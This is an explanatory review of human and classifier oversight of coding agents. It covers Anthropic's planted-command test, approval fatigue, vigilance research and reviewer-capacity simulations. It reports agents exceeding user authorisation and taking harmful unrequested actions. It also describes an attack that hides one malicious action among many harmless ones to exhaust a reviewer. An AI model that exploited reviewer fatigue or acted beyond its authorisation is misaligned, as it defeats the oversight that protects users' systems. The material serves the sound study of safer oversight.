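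Some agents write much larger pull requests than others. In Kraishan's data, the median pull request changed 52 lines if a human wrote it, 61 to 96 for four of the agents, and 495 for Claude Code. To review the median Claude Code change in the same time as the median human one, a reviewer would have to read more than nine times as fast. Claude Code's pull requests also waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours against 1–4 hours for the other agents. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier work in which projects merged larger agent changes less often, but the larger changes may have been worse, or reviewers may not have wanted to read them.

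Many developers say they can no longer keep up with reviewing agents' code. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to sort through 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, then built a theory of how agents affect review. The most common complaint is that agents produce more code while the number of reviewers stays the same. One writer described an engineer with 200 AI-generated pull requests to review in a sprint (typically two weeks) as "skimming, not reading". Another writer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-generated code than after writing code for twice as long.

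Writers also describe problems that fewer pull requests wouldn't solve. Agents' code tends to look polished, which can make reviewers less careful, and there may be no author who can explain why it works the way it does. Consistent with the second problem, Zhong and colleagues found that questions aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of reviewers' opening comments on human code but only 17% on agents' code.

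These accounts are opinions, some from companies that sell review tools, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as untested. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as reviewers gained experience. A growing backlog would explain the longer delay, but the delay does not show that busier reviewers missed more errors.

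Some developers treat an agent like an overconfident junior colleague and read every line it writes, which takes longer. Some teams instead require a person to approve only the important changes and leave routine ones to automated checks. That saves time, but a change wrongly classed as routine may introduce an error without anyone having read the code.

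## Developers approving dangerous commands one at a time

Reviewers usually see a pull request after the agent has written the code, when they can still reject it. A shell command, a typed instruction that the computer carries out directly, can delete a database as soon as it runs, and the finished code may show no sign of it. Coding agents therefore often ask the user before running one. In August 2026, Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* to explain why a classifier, an AI model that judges whether an action is safe, would now make most of these decisions in Claude Code by default. The post includes a test of how well people answer these requests.

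### What the user sees

Anthropic's documentation shows a typical approval prompt. It is titled "Bash command" (Bash is a program that runs shell commands) and shows a one-line description, "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The prompt asks whether to proceed and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode, in which the classifier decides; or no. If the user answers no and adds a reason, the agent takes it into account and continues, but without a reason it stops.

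Claude Code runs commands that only read, such as listing a folder or searching a file, without prompting the user for approval. If the user chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves the rule for future sessions in the same project, so one hasty choice can remove many later chances to check.

Most approval prompts show little more than a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of agent products. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the user had approved something that the prompt did not adequately explain. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. In 80 of the reports, approval was automatic, so the user had no prompt to read.

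### The test with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. It calls them "paid professional testers", but they are "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic does not report how much programming experience they had or how often they had used a coding agent. They worked in an environment set up for the study instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured.

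Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers caught (that is, refused) 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

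| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, but the testers would have added almost nothing to what the classifier blocked on its own. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too.

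Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this test, although the testers' rate could be calculated from how often they refused ordinary prompts. Without these rates, the testers' 13.6% and the classifier's 89% are hard to interpret. If the testers also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, they could not tell the two kinds apart at all. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do with prompts in general, they had some ability to recognise danger but seldom used it.

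The testers may have been less careful than they would be at work because they had no data of their own to lose. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found in a survey that 82% of practitioners said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Knowing that they were being evaluated could also have made the testers more careful. Neither effect is likely to reverse the result, because the gap between the testers and the classifier is so wide. Even if testers had refused three times as many dangerous commands on their own projects, they would have caught 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

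Real approvals can also be harder than those in the test, because an agent's mistakes can look like sensible steps in the task. Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, without giving examples, so a tester who read one should usually have had an easy decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder case, adapted from the company's incident log. A user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. As with Grigorev's `terraform destroy`, knowing to refuse such a command takes information that the approval prompt may not contain.

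### Fewer refusals later in the session

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline, often called approval fatigue, accounts for little of the low average, because most testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. If testers had refused 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143.

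Tiredness is one possible cause of the decline. Judging one command after another takes effort, and the decline resembles the vigilance decrement, the drop in detection over time seen in laboratory research on monitoring tasks. If tiredness is the main cause, a break should restore much of the lost catch rate.

People also learn to answer a familiar-looking box out of habit, without reading it. *The Fog of Warnings*, an online experiment, found that people who had become used to frequent notifications unrelated to security also paid less attention to a one-time security warning and were less likely to heed it. Its analysis attributed this to habituation spreading from one kind of message to another, and ruled out fatigue. Habituation should spread at least as easily in Claude Code, where a dangerous command can appear in the same box as a harmless one. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo,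 Cranor and colleagues, follows up a 2013 experiment in which participants answered the same pop-up repeatedly and the researchers then changed its text to see who noticed.

Testers may also have had good reason to skim. Reading 50 prompts at 10 seconds each takes more than eight minutes, and a tester who found nothing wrong in any of them could reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. Skimming saves time on almost every prompt, but it risks approving the rare dangerous command. A break would do little to change this, because the tester would come back with the same expectation.

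The catch rate could also have fallen without any individual tester becoming less careful. Each person saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare people who saw it early with other people who saw it late. People who answer without reading get through more prompts in the same time, so they may be overrepresented among those who reach 50 prompts. Suppose careful testers refuse 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones refuse 5%, however many prompts they have seen. If 80% of the people tested early are careful and everyone tested late is hasty, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%. A difference this large between the groups is unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall. Longer sessions may also have involved different tasks.

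An experiment could separate these causes by giving everyone the same number of prompts, placing the dangerous one at random, and letting some participants rest first. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose where to place the dangerous command, or how many testers had already answered 50 prompts when it appeared.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. Most commands are harmless, so even careful users would approve most prompts, but Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

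Careful and careless users can have the same approval rate. Suppose two groups each answer 10,000 prompts, 20 of which are for dangerous commands. The careful group refuses all 20, plus 280 harmless commands that it considers unnecessary or badly chosen. The careless group refuses 300 commands at random, which on average stops fewer than one of the dangerous ones. Both groups approve 97%. The planted-command test is much better evidence of poor checking than the approval rate because it recorded what people did when they should have refused.

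The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the agents may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing. The mix of users answering prompts may also have changed, because Anthropic introduced auto mode in March and users tend to automate more approvals as they gain experience.

Users reject plans much more often than commands. Claude Code can research a task and propose a plan before it edits anything, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, so they evidently don't approve everything an agent proposes. But rejecting a plan is a different kind of decision from rejecting a command. According to Anthropic's documentation, the option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell the agent what to change. A user might choose it because the plan is dangerous, or because they want a different layout for a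 web page. A plan also describes the whole task, so the user can compare it with what they wanted, while a command is only a small technical step.

Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The approval rate therefore covers only the remaining prompts, and an agent's most damaging command may have run without one.

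### What developers say they do

Developers' self-reports are more favorable than the test results. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that stopping to click every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

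In the same survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of requests they had not expected. If Anthropic's testers had done this, they should have noticed a clearly dangerous command. Either the testers were less careful than these practitioners, or people overestimate how much they read. Users also have to read at least part of a request to know that it needs a closer look.

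Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not seem to check its actions any more closely than other developers do. They may catch a faulty function and still approve a command that deletes a folder. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, including running destructive commands and reading passwords or other secrets. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

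Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavier users might both hear about more problems and answer more prompts. The survey cannot show why the difference exists. Developers who approve freely may, for instance, run into more of the problems themselves.

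### Prompts in plain words

People can do much better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions. Every prompt described the action in plain language. The 34 participants who approved each action separately refused 59.6% of the unrequested actions and 5.9% of the required ones (the false alarm rate).

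Plain wording may have helped, but the experiment was also easier in other ways. Participants should have refused more than a third of the actions, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command. The study took about 11 minutes, and participants had just answered questions about which actions they would want an assistant to ask about. Some of the unrequested actions were also welcome. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

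Yan also tested whether people check better when they have fewer prompts to answer. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight of the required actions, and participants decided on the other ten of the 18 actions. They refused 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask each time, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Even 18 prompts may have been too few to cause much fatigue, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from removing prompts in sessions with hundreds.

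### The classifier's own errors

Anthropic's March account gives the classifier's error rates on three sets of actions. In 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data elsewhere, and 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

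Auto mode did far worse on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the spring version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In a later exercise with attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to find the classifier's failures, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic. These rates don't predict how many dangerous actions the classifier misses in ordinary use, because each depends on how the researchers chose the cases.

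In the August test, the testers let through 910 dangerous commands, nearly eight times as many as the 116 the classifier let through. That is a strong argument for the classifier over a typical user clicking through prompts. The 116 are still unacceptable, since even one of them could delete a production database. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still fails in 11% of cases.

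Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of harm, and found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, because the two modes may be flagged at different rates. If the systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, occurring in about 7 of every 10,000 sessions compared with 6 for manual approval. Users also choose their own mode, and those who approve manually may be working on riskier systems.

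Anthropic was defending a product change, and it chose which commands to plant and which results to publish. Its comparison also had no group of people who checked every command carefully, so the test doesn't show how many dangerous commands they would stop. Yet Anthropic's own advice depends on such checking. In March it wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who already checks every command carefully, and in August it still recommended that users review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

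## Attention over long and fast runs

A user who reads every command carefully at the start of a session may no longer do so an hour later. In Anthropic's test, refusals of dangerous commands fell from about 17% to 5%, but the test could not show whether any individual's attention had faded. Psychologists have measured this kind of change since the 1940s, mostly with tasks much simpler than following an AI agent.

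### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines that showed up on their screens. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he designed to imitate the operators' work. For two hours, an observer watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small jumps, about one a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double jump, which the observer had to report.

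Detection fell by 10–15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. An observer who caught 90% of the double jumps at first would have caught around 80% half an hour later. Anthropic's testers started with a much lower detection rate and lost about 70% of it, so the effect Mackworth found probably doesn't explain all of their decline.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed it, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025). Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so software that only reminds users to check an agent's work may not keep them attentive.

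Unlike Mackworth's observers, an agent's user often has other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel by hand while an automated system handled engine faults, and asked them to catch any faults it missed. They caught about 33% when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. When watching the engine was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other tasks monitored the engine less closely when the system's reliability was constant.

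In that experiment the automation failed repeatedly. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), it failed once in half an hour. Among people who were also doing other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment from the 1960s in which participants saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to say whether one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger disks were more common, participants caught a higher proportion of them but also raised more false alarms. Developers at work encounter errors far less often than participants in the planted-defect experiment did, so they may catch a smaller share.

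### Why detection falls

Psychologists still disagree about the cause of the vigilance decrement. One group of theories holds that watching is demanding and uses up a limited supply of attention. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* calls these resource-depletion theories. A second explanation is that people get bored and look away or think about something else. A third is that they still notice possible targets but become more reluctant to report them.

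All three would lower the catch rate, so the catch rate alone cannot separate them, a problem that *Beyond detection rate* finds in much vigilance research. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, also uses the false alarm rate. It measures how well someone tells targets from everything else, known as their sensitivity, as

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate),

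where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A person who guesses has a d′ of 0. The theory treats the person's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they report a target, as a separate quantity.

Suppose a user at first catches 80% of an agent's bad actions and wrongly flags 5% of its good ones. An hour later, the user catches 60% of the bad actions. The table shows what the false alarm rate would be under each explanation.

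| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
| Worse at telling bad actions from good | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Not looking a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 |

In the last row, the user judges actions as well as before when looking at them. But someone who knew only the two rates would calculate a lower d′ and conclude that the user's judgement had got worse. Klein and Feltmate warn that researchers can easily mistake inattention for a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

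Early experiments disagreed on whether sensitivity (d′) falls during a watch. In the 1960s Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory twice found no fall, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a clear one using a version of the clock test. A review in the 1970s found more than ten experiments with no fall and several with one, and many of those that found a fall used the clock test. Some researchers proposed that the speed of events explained the difference. In their account, a stricter criterion causes most of the decline in detection when events come slowly, and lost sensitivity matters more as events speed up. More recent work gives less weight to lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study that linked the decrement to lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses of attention, and later studies in which only the criterion and lapses of attention reliably predicted it.

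The explanations predict different problems for someone watching an agent. If watching uses up attention, the decline should be worse when the agent is fast and its trace is hard to read, and rest should help. If people stop paying attention, the decline should be worst in slow, uneventful runs, and the user should miss whole stretches of steps, including obvious errors. If the user's criterion for flagging an error becomes stricter, they would notice that a command looked odd but let it go because the last 50 odd-looking commands had been harmless. Rest would do little for that user, who needs a reason to expect errors.

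Inattention also has a different result with approval prompts than in the laboratory, where an observer who daydreams through a double jump does nothing. The agent won't continue until the user responds, and the quickest answer is usually yes, so an inattentive user may approve an action without checking it.

### What carries over to agents

Supervising an agent resembles the laboratory tasks in that errors are rare and most of what appears on the screen needs no response. It can also last about as long. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (2018) reports that typical laboratory sessions last from 40 minutes to several hours and that the tasks are usually monotonous rather than difficult.

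Supervising an agent can be both long and fast. Mackworth's observers knew exactly what a double jump looked like, but an agent's error can take almost any form. The user has to understand each step and compare it with the original request, the agent's earlier actions and its apparent plan. Laboratory studies suggest that this kind of comparison with memory makes the vigilance decrement worse when events also come quickly. They often put the rate at which speed starts to reduce sensitivity at about 24 events a minute. An agent that acts every four seconds stays below that, at 15 a minute, but a shell command takes much longer to judge than the jump of a pointer, so the threshold probably doesn't apply to agents.

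Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, which is like driving on an empty motorway, from sustained attention, which is like driving through a city at rush hour. An agent's user may need both within a few minutes, for example when the agent searches files uneventfully and then proposes a complicated change to a database. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgements to slow, careful ones in the middle of a task, and that agents' software should help them switch.

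Users have a large advantage over Mackworth's observers, who could never see a missed double jump again. An agent's trace stays on the screen, so a user who looks away can still catch an error by reading the trace later, though this helps only if the error is still reversible. Users can also stop watching altogether, but whether that is sensible depends on what the agent could damage in the meantime.

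Some users run several agents at once, and the flight simulation is the closest of these experiments to their situation. Its participants caught nearly every fault when they had one thing to watch, but only a third of the faults when they had other tasks and the automation was steady. A user who divides their time equally among four agents watches each run for a quarter of the time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists oversight that reaches its limit before people can intervene among the dangers of systems with many agents.

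### Fatigue and falling reliability in work with AI

Checking AI output seems to be tiring in itself. In *When Help Hurts*, an experiment reviewed by CHI 2026 map, Guangrui Fan and colleagues had 60 people do three Python tasks. Participants worked without AI and with three assistants that used the same model: suggestions inside the code, a chat window, and a form that structured their requests. With AI, they reported a lower workload, finished faster and wrote more correct code.

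Fan and colleagues also built an index of "verification load", the effort of checking and repairing the AI's output. It combines failures, the time until the code first compiled, how much code participants rewrote, their pauses, and how often they switched between activities. Stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise.

That does not establish that checking caused the fatigue, because tired people also pause more and make more mistakes, both of which raise the index. The experiment also took place mostly in a single session and used assistants that answer requests rather than agents that carry out long runs. Still, the results suggest that an assistant can make each task easier while the effort of checking its work builds up over several tasks.

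*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased workload when developers were trying to understand existing code, at every level of experience and for code of every size. It attributes the increase to developers still having to understand the code themselves while also managing the AI and comparing its answers with their own understanding. Workload fell for Fan and colleagues' participants, possibly because they were writing code, which an assistant can do for them. A user supervising an agent is mostly trying to understand the agent's work, so the finding about understanding code may be the better guide.

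Fatigue also appears in a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers, which Hallsworth describes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*. Overseeing AI brought a mental fatigue, which the researchers call "AI brain fry", that was linked to more errors and to plans to quit, though a survey cannot show which came first. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports an emergency-department trial in which doctors used an accurate AI tool less as their shifts went on. If users treat checking tools the same way, a tool that they have to open themselves will get the least use when they are most tired.

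An AI can also become less reliable while someone is using it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

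| Cases | AI accuracy | Participants' accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

The AI was wrong in all of the last ten cases, so participants' 58% accuracy there means that they rejected 58% of its errors. Random guessing would have rejected half, and anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by giving the opposite answer. The researchers had also paired each sound in those cases with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken. Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

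Half the participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but in the last ten cases they scored 52%, against 65% for the others, because they changed correct answers to match a wrong recommendation. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the overall decline, since the accuracy of their first answers did not drop significantly as the session went on. The researchers suggest that participants began to doubt themselves before they began to doubt the AI.

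The session was short and had a break halfway through, so it reveals little about long runs. It does show that people can stay alert enough to do a task well and still miss an AI's errors in it. Participants in the flight simulation did better when reliability varied, but it both rose and fell, and the faults were easy to see. An agent that gradually loses track of its instructions over a long run would be more like the failing heart-sound AI.

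None of these experiments varied the length or speed of an agent's run while keeping its errors the same. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (June 2026), Turan simulated how reviewers tire when approving agents' actions, but measuring this was still future work.

### When more prompts catch fewer errors

In Turan's simulation, a program called a guard gives each of an agent's proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a chosen threshold go ahead automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. A dangerous action can therefore get through if the guard scores it below the threshold or if the reviewer approves it.

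The reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C prompts, and then the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by 2 percentage points with each further prompt until it reaches 20%. Written as a formula, reliability at prompt ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to prompt 25, half at prompt 50, and one in five from prompt 65 onwards.

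Turan ran this on 125 coding-agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% and let 22% through, compared with 39% when every action went to the reviewer.

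An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard sent only 26%, the attack failed every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

These numbers follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and the curve isn't based on human data. Real reviewers miss things even when they are fresh, as Anthropic's testers did. The curve also omits recovery, so a prompt tires the reviewer as much after a quiet hour as after a busy minute.

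A smaller example with a different curve shows where the benefit comes from. Suppose that after n prompts a user catches a dangerous action with probability 0.8 × exp(−n/50), which is 80% at the start, 29% after 50 prompts and 11% after 100. An agent takes 200 actions, and 10 of them, spread evenly through the run, are dangerous.

| What the user sees | Dangerous actions shown | Expected catches |
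|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 10 | 2.0 |
| 40 actions chosen at random | 2 | 1.1 |
| The 40 riskiest actions | 8 | 4.4 |
| All 200, with full recovery after every 40 | 10 | 5.5 |

Showing users only the 40 riskiest actions more than doubles the number of errors they catch, even though two dangerous actions go ahead without a prompt. Cutting the number of prompts helps only if the software can identify risky actions, since users catch fewer errors with 40 random prompts than with all 200. In this example, the 40 prompts must include at least four of the dangerous actions to do better than prompting for everything.

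The starting level matters as much as the decline. If the user's catch rate started at 17%, as it did for Anthropic's testers, instead of 80%, every figure in the last column would shrink by the same proportion. The user would catch about 0.9 of the 10 dangerous actions if prompted only for the 40 riskiest actions, and 0.4 if prompted for all 200. Prompting only for the riskiest actions would still roughly double the catches, but about nine of the ten dangerous actions would go ahead.

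On this curve, a user would still have over a 55% chance of catching a mistake at the eighteenth prompt. Yan's experiment, which cut 18 prompts to 10 without improving the results, was therefore probably too short to test the idea.

### Breaks, rotation and planted errors

Breaks have the best laboratory support. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. The last row of the table optimistically assumes that a break restores attention completely, but even partial recovery would help. Breaks are easy to arrange with approval prompts, because the agent waits for the user's answer. If the agent keeps running, the user has to pause it or find someone to take over.

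Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations rotate the people who oversee agents and train them to recognise signs of fatigue. None of the agent experiments described so far has tried either measure. Rotation is not possible for a programmer working alone, who has nobody to hand over to. Where it is possible, unlike in clock-watching, the new person has to learn what the agent is doing and what it has already changed. Bainbridge's plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes early for that reason.

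Planting test errors among the real actions would make errors less rare. In clock-test research from the 1960s, adding artificial signals reduced the decline in detection over time if they resembled the real ones, but not if they looked clearly different. Someone would therefore have to keep inventing realistic mistakes, or users would learn to spot only the fakes. The disk experiment suggests that users would also refuse more harmless actions. Planted errors also take up attention, so adding ten to the 40 riskiest prompts in the example would reduce the expected number of real errors caught from 4.4 to 4.0, unless they made the user at least 9% better at catching real errors.

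Planted errors would also give users feedback, which helped in the clock test. Users otherwise get little feedback, because they seldom find out about a silent defect they accepted. Feedback may also explain part of the improvement between rounds in the planted-defect experiment. Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure its testers, but the same method would also work for keeping them alert.

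Software could also track how long users take to answer and step in when the time falls, but answer times are hard to interpret. In one of the clock experiments, participants also had to respond to a separate light signal. They were best at detecting the pointer's jumps and avoiding false alarms when they responded to the light quickly, so speed was a sign of alertness. With approval prompts, a fast answer may mean that the user is skimming, or that they have seen the same harmless command 30 times. A long, unfamiliar command approved in half a second is a clearer case, since nobody could have read it in that time. Software could reasonably ask the user to look again, although this adds another prompt that they might approve without reading.

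## How supervision changes with experience

Supervision also changes over months of use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage records from Claude Code, a coding agent that at the time asked for approval by default. New users mostly approved its actions one at a time. With experience, more of them let it act without step-by-step approval and interrupted it when they wanted something different.

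### From approving to interrupting

Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

The median run lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as many new users joined. The growth was steady across model releases, so Anthropic thinks it partly reflects growing trust and more ambitious tasks. But long runs do not always contain much unwatched work. *AI Agent Autonomy*, from the newsletter jellyfishresearch, describes one that lasted over three hours because the agent was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

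The experienced users may also have differed from the beginners in other ways. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published its results in February had to average about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been willing to delegate from the start. If so, experience explains less of the difference between the groups than it appears to.

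### Watching more or checking less

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users switch from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. But the same figures could come from users who check less and interrupt for other reasons. For example, Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from them.

Automatic approval could also raise the interruption rate by itself. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing one, but with automatic approval the only way to stop it is to interrupt. This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and all sessions had the same number of runs, users would have to interrupt about 21% of automatic runs and only 1% of manual ones:

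new users: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%

experienced users: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

Anthropic also had Claude work out why people interrupted, using a sample of 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common reasons.

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
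| The user wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the top category clearly includes errors, and it also covers users adding information they had left out. The published breakdown does not separate new users from experienced ones, so the additional interruptions could be corrections, impatience or changes of mind.

Even if every interruption in the top category stopped a real error, the share of errors that users catch would remain unknown, because the total number of errors is unknown. In 1,000 runs, new users would interrupt 50 times and experienced users 90 times. If 32% of each group's interruptions stopped an error, new users would catch 16 errors and experienced users about 29. But if the new users' runs contained 40 errors and the experienced users' runs contained 100 because their tasks were harder, new users would catch 40% of errors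 and experienced users only 29%, despite interrupting nearly twice as often.

Interruption counts also don't measure timing. Grigorev's late cancellation of the duplicates would count the same as an interruption that prevented all the damage. His approval of the destroy command would not be counted.

Researchers would need to know what went wrong in each run, including runs that nobody interrupted, to tell the two explanations apart. If experienced users are watching closely, they should interrupt soon after an error appears, and fewer errors should remain at the end of the run. If they are checking less, more errors should be discovered later, and many interruptions should be unrelated to errors. In the cleanest test, researchers would give new and experienced users the same tasks and the same agent, plant errors at known points, and record when each person stopped the run.

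Usage records could partly show how supervision changes with experience. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups wrote questions for Claude to answer about each conversation and saw only the combined results. Researchers could use this method to find out what the agent did just before each user interrupted it, and compare the results by users' experience. The method would work less well for silent defects, which may leave no sign in the conversation.

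### Later usage records

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their agent logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted about 4.5% of runs, and this rate stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 even though developers delegated much more. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the code that developers kept rose from under 20% in February to over 50%.

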